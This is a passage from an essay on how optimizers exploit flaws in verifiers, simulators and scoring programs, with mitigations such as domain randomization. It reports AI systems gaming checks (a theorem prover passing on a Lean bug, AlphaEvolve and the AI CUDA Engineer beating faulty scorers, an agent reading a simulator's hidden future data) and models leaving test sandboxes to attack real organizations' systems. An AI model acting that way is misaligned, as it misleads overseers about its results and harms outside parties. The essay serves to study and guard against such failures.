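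Developers fixed most of the reported bugs, and Yang and colleagues measured the improvement by compiling a million random programs with successive versions of LLVM and GCC. LLVM 2.4 produced wrong code for 7.5 per cent of the programs, and LLVM 2.8 for about 2 in a million. GCC's rate fell only about eightfold between versions 4.1 and 4.5, to 54 in a million. These rates apply to the kind of program Csmith generated, which at the time contained no strings or floating-point numbers, so a different search could still have found many bugs.

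CompCert is a C compiler with a verified core, which rewrites programs to make them faster and is proven not to change what they do. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in an early stage that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction takes a 16-bit number, which cannot be below −32,768, but CompCert gave it −44,432. The description left out this limit because its author expected the assembler, the next program to process the code, to reject such numbers, which it did.

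Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified core after about six years of processor time. They had designed Csmith to concentrate on that part of a compiler, and it found bugs there in all the other compilers they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover the operations behind the six bugs, and by early 2011 Csmith could not make the newest version produce wrong code. Csmith is a weak search in that it doesn't learn from near misses. But the proof covers every program, so even a much stronger search could succeed only by finding a mistake in the proof's assumptions or in the software that checked it.

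### Where the proofs stop

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. The rules that keep the copies in agreement when machines crash or messages get lost are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults, including mistakes in these rules. They found no mistakes of this kind, whereas mature systems without proofs have many.

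They did find 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven involved the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. One system, Verdi, erased its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost both. A user could also insert extra commands into Verdi by putting a line break in a request. Another system, Chapar, relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once, but used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages.

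Two bugs were in the specifications, the written descriptions that the programs are proved to satisfy. The servers in the third system, IronFleet, correctly ignored repeated requests, but the specification didn't require this. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the servers no longer ignored them, the program still passed verification. The last three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could let an incorrect program pass.

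One of the eleven shim-layer bugs could arguably count against the verified code. A function generated from Verdi's verified program gave the right answers but used more memory as its list of entries grew. It crashed the server when another machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not account for the size of the computer's memory.

All of these bugs were at the boundaries of the verified code, in parts that typically contained only a few hundred lines. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim-layer bugs. Three research prototypes are too few to establish a rate. Fonseca and colleagues also did not look for faults in the operating system or hardware, which may have contained more.

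A much faster search in 2026 found a similar pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs. One theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The tester had an AI agent look for bugs, and removed the proofs first so that it wouldn't give up early on code it knew was verified. The agent ran 16 automated testing programs, which tried about 105 million inputs in 19 hours.

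Testing found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, but it did crash the unverified part that reads the headers of archive files. It also exposed a serious fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code beneath every Lean program. A 156-byte file could list its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long. The runtime added 24 to this number, which wrapped round to 23, so it reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read the whole file into them. The tests mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, so they provide less evidence about whether lean-zip always returns the right data.

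### A correct optimization that exposes a password

A proof can also leave out part of the machine, so a correct compiler can make a program less secure. D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, describe a function that reads a password, uses it, and then overwrites it with zeros so that nobody can find it in memory later. Because nothing in the program reads the zeros, a standard optimization called dead store elimination removes the overwrite, and the password stays in memory.

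Researchers have proved this optimization correct in several ways. The proofs show that the program still computes the same results, but they describe the program's variables and not the physical memory, where old values remain until something overwrites them. Other proven optimizations have similar effects. For example, a compiler may make a program load a secret before checking whether the user has permission to use it, and erase the secret if not, because this is usually faster.

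Here, the compiler exposed the password while making the program faster, without anyone searching for a security hole. This is a gap beneath an abstraction, because if the proof's model were exactly true, no old values would remain and removing the zeros would be harmless. The example is closer to what the systematic view predicts than a bug hunt is. But the compiler applies fixed rules and doesn't search, so the example can't show that more optimization pressure makes such losses more likely.

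Engineers can close the gap once they know about it. Microsoft supplies a function that erases secrets and that its compiler does not remove. Turning off all optimization also works, but can make a program about five times slower. D'Silva and colleagues propose including the machine's state in the proof's model, and show that existing proof methods could then detect the problem.

### False theorems in Lean

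Proof checkers are among the most carefully designed programs, because so much else relies on them. In Lean, people and AI systems can construct a proof however they like, and a relatively small program called the *kernel* then checks every step. The official kernel is not verified, but programmers have written independent checkers to compare with it.

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for five faults that could let someone prove any statement, true or false. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.1. Someone could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, which the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs prevents.

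The second fault got past that procedure. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, produced with help from AI. A security notice from Openwall (2026) reports that both the kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2 explain that Kumar had exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda at the same time.

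Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the other three after using the company's internal models to look for faults. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0, all three require deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people checking their own work.

| Fault | Where it was | What independent checkers did |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz "disproof" | Kernel's handling of nested data types | Nanoda accepted it because of a separate bug |
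| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier comparisons | Kernel's store of past results | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Missing check when deciding whether an expression is a proposition | Kernel | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
| Overflow in a counter used to manage memory | Runtime beneath the kernel | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated C compilers give the same wrong output for a program. However, Nanoda, a second proof checker, shared one of the kernel's faults, so using a second checker helps but can't guarantee that a proof is sound.

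The developers also dealt with errors in software that Lean depends on. Lean 4.33.1 requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers, because older versions could in rare cases make Lean accept incorrect results (Lean, 2026). A programmer offered this same kind of software as a counterexample to Spolsky's law of leaky abstractions.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to mark a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). It had found the fault that made this possible while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The fault was not in the kernel's logic but in Lean's compiled code for extracting part of a string, which did not match the mathematical definition used in its proofs.

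A proof that almost exploits one of these faults is rejected, so a search that depends on gradual improvement would have little to build on. The people and models that found the faults presumably studied the code, like the attacker in Yudkowsky's kilobyte example. This supports the argument that more capable systems have less need for a gradual path. But besides patching each fault, the developers made the kernel check the rules it generates for new data types, which should block other exploits that produce malformed rules.

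The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models of different ability on the same well-defended computer network, which had no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), an earlier model never compromised the network, while two later ones did so in every completed run. Stronger search therefore found gaps that weaker search had missed, although the models were assigned to break in.

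### A prover that was only supposed to prove theorems

The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model, to write proofs that Lean would accept, not to look for faults. At the end of April 2025, the company reported a record 49 solutions to a set of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Jiang (2025) started *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, an online discussion of the result, and within a day another participant noticed that two proofs in DeepSeek's paper seemed to prove nothing. InfoQ (2025) reported similar doubts from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI.

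The suspicious proofs used `apply?`, a command that makes Lean search for a helpful theorem. If no theorem finishes the proof, Lean fills the hole with a placeholder and normally warns that the proof is incomplete. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced three of the model's wrong proofs to a fault in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used. If a proof combined `apply?` with a certain kind of type error, Lean displayed neither the warning nor the error message. It also stopped before adding the theorem to its list of results, so the kernel never checked the proof and nobody could use the false theorem to prove anything else. DeepSeek's software apparently counted a proof as correct if Lean displayed no warnings or errors.

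DeepSeek had wrongly assumed that a file without error messages contained a proof, and the model scored well because of this mistake. Its proofs therefore exploit a gap, although the optimizer that produced them had another goal. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, points out that the smaller of the model's two versions often used a function that can trigger the fault. This suggests that training had reinforced the trick, though Rute and Zhu worked from finished proofs, not training records.

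The exploit probably had little effect on one of the model's main results. Rute expected the model's score on MiniF2F, another standard set of problems, to fall by less than a percentage point after correction. A proof either passes or fails, so the trick gave no advantage on problems the model could already solve. Rute also lists problems that were mistranslated into Lean, some of which became trivially true. A model that solves one of these is exploiting a badly written objective and doesn't need a fault in Lean.

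The case also fits the sloppy-implementation view fairly well. Lean's developers had fixed the fault in version 4.13.0, before DeepSeek released the model. Even in the old version, a standard command that lists a theorem's assumptions would have revealed that the theorem did not exist. Another team's checking software also flagged one of the published proofs as incomplete.

But Zhu soon found a variant that still worked in the current version of Lean despite the earlier repair, and the developers fixed it within days. One participant in Rute's discussion expected any prover trained by reinforcement learning to use any exploit it found, and urged developers to use the safest available checks during training, before the model can learn the exploit.

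## Observations of language-model agents at work

DeepSeek trained its prover only to write proofs, but the prover benefited from a bug in Lean. Other language models, and searches that use them, have taken similar shortcuts in mathematics, scheduling and security exercises. Unlike evolution and simple learned controllers, language models can read source code, draw on what people have written about programming, and write their own search programs, so they might find gaps that those older optimizers could not.

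### Loose checkers in mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to improve computer programs. The model rewrites some of the best programs so far, a scoring program supplied by the user ranks the new versions, and the cycle repeats. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems. Most involve finding an object, such as a function or an arrangement of spheres, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Each program the model writes is usually itself a search with a time limit, such as 100 seconds, so a single reply from the model can produce a program that tests millions of candidates.

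The first problem they tried was about functions that overlap heavily with shifted copies of themselves. The score for a function f was the smallest value of

∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx

for any shift t between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the total area under f. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their scoring program estimated the integrals from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimate inaccurate and earned an impossibly high score. For example, a function that equals 1 at each of the chosen points and 0 everywhere else would have no area, but the program would estimate the same area as for a function that equals 1 everywhere. As with the checkerboards in structural design,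 the numerical method was sound for ordinary use, but the search found cases where it failed.

The researchers did not return to this problem. For four related problems, they allowed only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of equal width. A computer can calculate the overlaps of such functions exactly, apart from rounding, so the restriction removed the false solutions. AlphaEvolve still improved the best known bound on all four problems. On one, it raised a lower bound from 0.889 to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps, after another group had reached 0.902.

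A second exploit came from a mistake in the score itself. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. The problem was to find how few triangles a large graph can contain with a given share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs. The scoring program plotted each graph's share of triangles against its share of edges, joined neighbouring points on the plot with straight lines, and gave a higher score for a smaller area under the lines.

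The true curve, which gives the fewest triangles possible for each number of edges, bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass through values that no graph can have. A large graph with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, and one with two thirds of them can have as few as 22.2 per cent of all possible triangles. Halfway between these points, the straight line gives 11.1 per cent, but the true minimum is 11.9 per cent. AlphaEvolve placed its graphs where the lines cut off the most area, and so scored better than the theoretical optimum.

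The formula itself was wrong, so exact arithmetic would not have prevented this. The failure came from a badly chosen objective rather than a gap beneath an abstraction. The researchers replaced the straight lines with a boundary based on two facts: the minimum share of triangles never falls as the share of edges rises, and it rises at most three times as fast. The new boundary could lie above the true curve but never below it, so only better graphs could improve the score, and AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. An approximate checker can therefore be safe if its errors only ever count against the candidate.

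Georgiev and colleagues blocked some other tricks in advance. One problem is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders could meet so far away that a small numerical error would pass for contact, so the scoring program required every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide. Mathematicians have proved that a solution exists for seven cylinders, and the total error in that case fell to about 10⁻²³. There is probably no solution for eight, and the error never fell below 0.003. The result for eight is some evidence that the checker was sound, because if no solution exists, the search could have brought the error close to zero only by exploiting a remaining weakness.

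In a problem about points and lines, floating-point arithmetic cannot determine whether a point lies exactly on a line, so the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This restriction excludes some valid arrangements. For another problem, they compared a fast floating-point checker, which they describe as leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions.

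Even an exact checker tests only the cases it is given. In a tiling puzzle, Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. One program found the best tiling for every such grid but performed unevenly on other sizes. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the expected result for prime numbers near a billion. The researchers traced the improvement to features that stop mattering as the numbers grow, so the result did little to answer the general question they cared about.

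The paper reports on every problem attempted, including the failures, which makes it a better sample than a collection of anecdotes. But it doesn't count how many runs ended in an exploit. On a problem with a reliable checker, it compares 50 runs using a cheap language model with 20 using an expensive one, and the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. Repeating the comparison with a checker that can be exploited would show directly whether a stronger model exploits it more often.

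### Programs scored on speed or cost

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and evolve code for graphics processors. Sakana reported that some of its programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. Outside programmers tested the code and found that one supposedly very fast program was slower than the standard version. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in some cases let a program avoid the correctness check. The designers had assumed that a fast program must also have performed the required computation.

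*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) describes a similar episode in more detail. It compares three systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. In one task, the program had to finish a computing job before a deadline as cheaply as possible. At each step it could rent a cheap machine that the provider could take back at any time, rent a reliable but more expensive one, or wait. A simulator replayed real records of when cheap machines had been available. The program was supposed to know only whether a cheap machine was available at that moment.

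During development, one of the three systems, an adaptation of the programmer Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, produced a program that read the whole future record from the simulator's internal state. Its cost was $85.40, against $87.60 for the best legitimate program and $96.50 for the program that all three systems started from. Borthwick and colleagues call the exploit far better than any legitimate program, but it cost only about 2.5 per cent less than the best one. As in the rare-bug example, that small unfair advantage was enough to win. Someone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken the exploit for a slightly better scheduling rule.

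Borthwick and colleagues redesigned the interface so that the program receives only a few current values, such as the time elapsed, the work completed and whether a cheap machine is available. With the exploit blocked, Autoresearch still produced the best legitimate program in the comparison, which was 87 lines long, and the researchers report no further exploit.

The other two systems did not find the exploit in more than 20 preliminary runs. Borthwick and colleagues suggest that agents with tools are especially likely to find such shortcuts when they explore freely in one long session, as Autoresearch does. But RoboPhD, one of the other two systems, also gave its model tools for editing files and running code, so tools alone cannot explain the difference. Twenty runs without an exploit are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and the number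 of Autoresearch runs is unknown. The episode is therefore weak evidence that one kind of search is more prone to exploits than another.

### Security tests with a live internet connection

The AI company Anthropic measures how well its Claude models can break into computers by giving them capture-the-flag exercises. In each one, the model has to find a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine in a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models in six such runs had entered the real systems of three organizations. A second review found a fourth incident, and in September Anthropic published an assessment of all four, which involved four models and seven runs.

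The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, both assumed this was true, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open. The prompts also did not state which systems were off limits. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, could have exposed the error.

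This was a careless gap. Finding it did not require strong search, because an ordinary attempt to reach an outside address would have succeeded. Once outside, the models in the first three incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. They were probably not exploiting the gap in the strict sense, because the flag was presumably on a simulated machine and they could not have obtained it from real companies' systems.

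OpenAI had disclosed a more troubling case nine days before Anthropic's first report. According to Anthropic's summary, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. This is better evidence for the systematic view because the models had to break through a barrier instead of using an existing opening. A third case doesn't concern isolation, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access before the model took unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

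### Whether the models knew

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, but it withdrew much of that explanation in September. Mythos 5 had repeatedly concluded in its written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. But when researchers showed single pieces of the evidence to copies of the model without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

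Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized its target was real. That may have been luck, because it usually continued when researchers reran it from points in the record of that run.

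These results bear on Turner's argument that an agent with suitable values would recognize an exploit as a failure. Such an agent has to judge its situation fairly while trying to finish a task, and the task seems to have distorted Mythos 5's judgement. The internal model could recognize exploits as failures, though not reliably.

### One in 23,500, or four in five

The rate of such incidents depends heavily on which runs one counts. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have obtained internet access, and six led to incidents, or about one in 23,500. The later review covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. Most of these runs presumably had no open internet connection to misuse, so the low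 rates mainly reflect how rarely the opportunity arose.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with a similar misconfiguration, in which the flag could not be found within the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. The figures also don't show how often a model would leave the permitted systems if it could find the flag inside them.

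The fall from 80 to 30 per cent doesn't fit a simple rule that newer models exploit gaps more often. Anthropic suspects that changes in training reduced the biased reasoning, though it found no single cause. The habits a model learns in training can evidently counteract optimization pressure to exploit gaps.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted behaviour this serious. None included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Nobody had planned such an exercise, so nobody tested for it. Designers' tests can miss gaps in a simulator for the same reason.

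### How deep the gaps lay

| Case | What the designers assumed | Where the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's irregular functions | A limited number of points represents the whole function | Numerical method beneath the score |
| AlphaEvolve's triangles | Straight lines join possible values | The scoring formula itself |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Every program's answers get checked | Memory handling in the evaluation code |
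| Cloud scheduling | The program cannot see the future | Simulator data within the program's reach |
| Anthropic's security tests | The network has no internet access | Network configuration |
| OpenAI's security tests | The environment is isolated | A previously unknown software vulnerability |

Five of the six gaps were close to the surface, in a formula, a scoring program, an interface or a setting. Only the last required a model to defeat a working barrier. The faults in Lean's kernel were deeper than most of these, but the people and models that found them were looking for faults.

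None of the six cases involved a physical effect like those in Thompson's and Layzell's circuits, perhaps partly because of how agents earn their scores. Thompson's equipment measured voltages, so anything that shifted a voltage could affect the score. A language-model agent usually acts through text and code, and another program grades the result, so a physical effect would help only if it changed what the grading program reads. The AI CUDA Engineer came closest, since its score depended on running times on real chips, but its false speedups came from the evaluation code. An agent that can easily exploit a software flaw also has no reason to look for a physical effect. The cases therefore do not show whether agents would turn to physical effects if engineers fixed the software flaws.

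### Discovery or recall

Language models learn from human text that includes discussions of security holes and programs that cheat, so when they exploit a gap, they may be repeating a known trick rather than discovering the gap themselves. AlphaEvolve certainly recalls known results when it can. On two classical inequalities whose solutions are in the literature, it guessed the right kind of function within about two rounds, while an ordinary numerical search would only have approximated it.

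The model probably did not recall the triangle exploit from its training data. The prompt asked for lists of numbers without revealing the problem, and the researchers had devised the flawed score for that experiment, so the model could not have read about this weakness. But the exploit may not have needed much insight, because any program that adjusts 100 graphs to lower a score will drift towards a flaw that lowers it further.

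The scheduling exploit probably combined the two. Programmers know that one piece of Python code can often inspect another's data, and a language model will have seen many examples of this. The model still had to find where this simulator kept its future records. The same may be true of DeepSeek's prover, which combined a familiar Lean command with an obscure fault.

Dharna and colleagues discuss the broader question of whether AI can create knowledge or only interpolate between its training examples. They point to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It rediscovered corner patterns that people had developed over centuries, then abandoned some of them for patterns of its own. Selecting for results can therefore take a system beyond human knowledge, and language models increasingly train and search in the same way. But AlphaGo Zero started without human games, so its example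 doesn't show how much a language model's exploits depend on its training text.

Whether agents recall known tricks or discover new gaps affects how designers should guard against exploits. If agents mostly recall tricks, a list of known exploits will catch many of them, and a new kind of environment should be fairly safe until people write about its weaknesses. If agents discover gaps, neither the list nor the environment's novelty will give protection for long. Researchers could test this by planting two gaps in a newly written simulator, one of a familiar kind and one with no published precedent, and making them equally rewarding and equally easy to reach. An agent that relied on recall would find the familiar gap much more often.

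## What engineers do to keep optimizers inside the model, and how well it works

An engineer can stop a search from exploiting a gap by repairing it, keeping the search away from it, or scoring candidates so that exploiting it brings no advantage. Repair alone is unlikely to be enough because, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves, an imperfect model misranks some policies unless its errors leave the whole ranking unchanged. If the other two methods work without serious drawbacks, the sloppy-implementation view becomes more convincing, since careful engineers could then tolerate gaps they cannot repair.

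### Making irrelevant details unreliable

Nick Jakobi, a colleague of Thompson's at the University of Sussex, wanted to evolve robot controllers in simulators that needed little computation and were openly inaccurate. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) divides a simulator into two parts. The "base set" contains the interactions between robot and surroundings that the task needs, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. Everything else is there only because the program has to use some value. For example, a camera might report a brightness between 0 and 13 whenever it points at a dark wall. The range is a fact about the real camera, but the simulator's way of choosing a number within it is arbitrary.

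Jakobi's method randomly changes every arbitrary detail from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on such a detail then does well in some trials and badly in others, so it loses to one that ignores the detail. Jakobi also varies the base set slightly, by about as much as the simulator might be wrong, so that controllers learn to tolerate the simulator's errors.

The simulator has to vary from one trial to the next. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues added the same level of extra noise to a simulator in every trial. Evolution produced controllers that used the noise, and they failed badly on the real robot.

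Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, did not model the junction. It moved the robot along one straight corridor and then dropped it into the middle of another, facing the wall. In reality there would have been an opening behind the robot, so the simulator made the sensor readings from that area sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. Evolution took about four hours and simulated driving that would have taken a real robot 17 months. The evolved controller succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

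A second robot, which moved on a motorized frame and saw through a camera, had to approach a triangle and avoid a square under flashing disco lights. The robot had a warped mirror and loose drive belts, but its controller succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened while Jakobi was polishing the rails and blocking the light.

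### What noise cannot cover

The method depends on someone listing the arbitrary details, which Jakobi calls "subtle and hard to spot". A designer who never thought about a detail will not vary it. If too much varies, evolution may find no reliable controller at all. This happened with the camera robot until Jakobi replaced the type of neural network that earlier researchers had used. The method also keeps evolution from finding useful solutions that the designer didn't expect. Jakobi gives Thompson's circuit as an example of the opportunism that is lost.

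Varying a detail of a simulation helps only if the exploit fails in some of the variations. Sims's twitching creatures gained energy because Euler's method adds energy at every step, however short. With steps of 0.5 milliseconds, a simulated weight that bounces ten times a second ends each second with about 7 times the energy it started with. With steps of 1.5 milliseconds, it ends with about 360 times as much. Random step lengths would have changed how much energy the creatures gained from twitching, but they would still have gained some in every trial. Random prices would not have stopped the scheduling program that read future prices from its simulator's memory.

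How the trial scores are combined also matters. Jakobi averaged them, which worked because no single trial could earn a huge score. Suppose instead that the intended gait earns 10 points in every trial, while an exploit earns 50 points under one setting of the collision routine and nothing under the others. If that setting comes up in a tenth of trials, the exploit averages 5 points and loses. If it comes up in a quarter, the exploit averages 12.5 and wins. An exploit with no upper limit on its score could win even if it almost never worked. Scoring each candidate by its worst trial would prevent this, but it would also favour overly cautious behaviour.

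### Randomized simulators for modern robots

Roboticists now use a similar method called *domain randomization*. They train a policy in many versions of a simulator that differ in mass, friction, delay and other properties, hoping the real robot will behave like one more version. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright.

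Muratore and colleagues trained some policies in a single simulator that used the manufacturer's values for every property. These policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all ten with the pole. Most trials with policies trained in randomized simulators succeeded without further training on the real machines. All the policies did worse on the real cart than in simulation, which the researchers attribute to effects missing from their simulator, such as wear on a plastic gear.

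This is a large benefit, but we can't tell from it how much exploitation the randomization prevented. The policies from the single simulator also did worse in simulation when the researchers changed the friction, the weight of the ball or the delay before each action took effect, so they may simply have been tuned too closely to one set of values. To find out whether a policy had benefited from an error, researchers could correct the simulator and train again. If the best score dropped sharply, the policy had probably been exploiting the error; if it stayed about the same, the error had made the policy fragile without giving it an advantage.

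Engineers also have to choose the ranges, and they can use another optimizer to do it. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, warns against choosing ranges to maximize the score in simulation, because this can just make the simulated task easier. For example, the optimizer might find that high friction stops the robot from slipping. The review describes safer approaches, in which the optimizer looks for ranges that make the simulator match measurements from the real robot, or that produce policies that score well on that robot. Both need real trials, which reduces the savings from using a simulator.

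### Estimating how far a simulator flatters a policy

Even with randomization, a policy trains on a limited number of simulators and tends to look better on those than on others. Muratore and colleagues call this overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*. Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of policy θ in simulator ξ. If training uses n simulators drawn at random, ξ₁ to ξₙ, the bias is

E[max_θ (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)],

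where E means the average over random draws. The first term is the score that the best policy for the training simulators gets on them, and the second is the highest score any policy can average over all simulators. The bias cannot be negative, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. On any set of training simulators, the policy that scores best there scores at least as well as the policy that is best overall.

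Suppose floors are equally likely to be slippery or rough. One gait earns 10 points on slippery floors and nothing on rough ones, another does the reverse, and a cautious gait earns 7.5 on both. A search that trains on a single floor always picks the gait that suits that floor. This gait scores 10 in training, while the best possible average across both kinds of floor is the cautious gait's 7.5, so the bias is 2.5. The chosen gait itself averages 5. With two training floors the bias falls to 1.25, and with ten it is about 0.08, with the search picking the wrong gait about 11 per cent of the time.

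In practice nobody can calculate the bias exactly, because that would require the best policy over every possible simulator. Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity as follows:

1. They train a candidate policy on a random set of simulators.
2. They draw several new sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. They compare each reference policy with the candidate on the simulators where the reference policy trained.
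4. They calculate an upper confidence limit for the average difference. If it is above a chosen threshold, they start again with more simulators.

If the reference policies are the best possible for their simulators, the average difference is the sum of the bias and the candidate's true shortfall from the best policy. Neither can be negative, so a small difference means both are small. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee the best possible policy, and a weak reference policy makes the candidate look better than it is. The method also needs much more simulation, because with ten reference policies and sets of equal size, only one eleventh of the simulated experience goes into training the candidate.

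The method has a more basic limit in detecting gaps beneath an abstraction, because it compares simulators with one another and assumes that the real machine falls within the range they cover. If every version of the simulator lets a robot's legs pass through each other, a policy that relies on it will do equally well in all of them, and the estimated difference will be small. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that the assumption holds for a physical system.

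### Evolving on several chips at once

To keep evolved circuits from depending on one piece of silicon, Thompson similarly proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips of the same model, chosen from separate batches to make them as different as possible. Heat pumps would hold the chips at different temperatures, and the supply voltage would vary too. A circuit would score well only if it worked under all these conditions. The chips could run at the same time, so the extra tests would not slow evolution.

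The circuit in Thompson's original run had apparently become tolerant of the temperatures it happened to be exposed to during evolution, so evolution might also produce tolerance of conditions that engineers chose deliberately. According to Whitley and colleagues, Thompson then designed an apparatus called the Evolvatron for evolving circuits under controlled variations.

Thompson admitted that success was not certain, because no set of tests can include every combination of conditions. Even if a finished circuit works on ten chips picked at random, up to 26 per cent of all chips could be unable to run it, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The share could be higher still if those ten chips were the ones used in evolution, because the search selected circuits that suit them, so a fair test would need chips that the search had never used.

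Whitley and colleagues explain that researchers and companies usually evolve circuits in simulation, because they need designs that work on any copy of a device. This is a simpler way to avoid the problem, since the search cannot use a physical effect that the simulator leaves out, although it can still exploit the simulator's own errors. Other engineers accept that chips differ and tune each one separately after manufacture. Whitley and colleagues cite a case in which this corrected small timing errors between the clocks on a chip.

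### Staying where the model is reliable

When designers know where a simulator is unreliable, they can forbid the policy to go there. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that learns to command all the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a fusion machine that holds very hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. If physicists know that a plasma simulator is poor at certain currents or shapes, they could subtract reward or end the trial whenever the plasma gets close to them. Jakobi's random sensor readings at the T-junction had much the same effect, since no controller could benefit from the part of the maze he had not modelled.

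This kind of avoidance protects only against known errors. If the simulator's errors start to raise the score before the forbidden region begins, avoidance can also push the search to the edge of that region. Designers therefore need to leave a margin, which may exclude some good solutions.

Pessimistic planning is meant to detect automatically where a model is unreliable. A program learns a model from recorded experience and penalizes actions that the recordings don't cover well. One way to find these actions is to train several models on the same data and see where they disagree. Kidambi and others introduced a well-known method of this kind, MOReL, in a 2020 paper.

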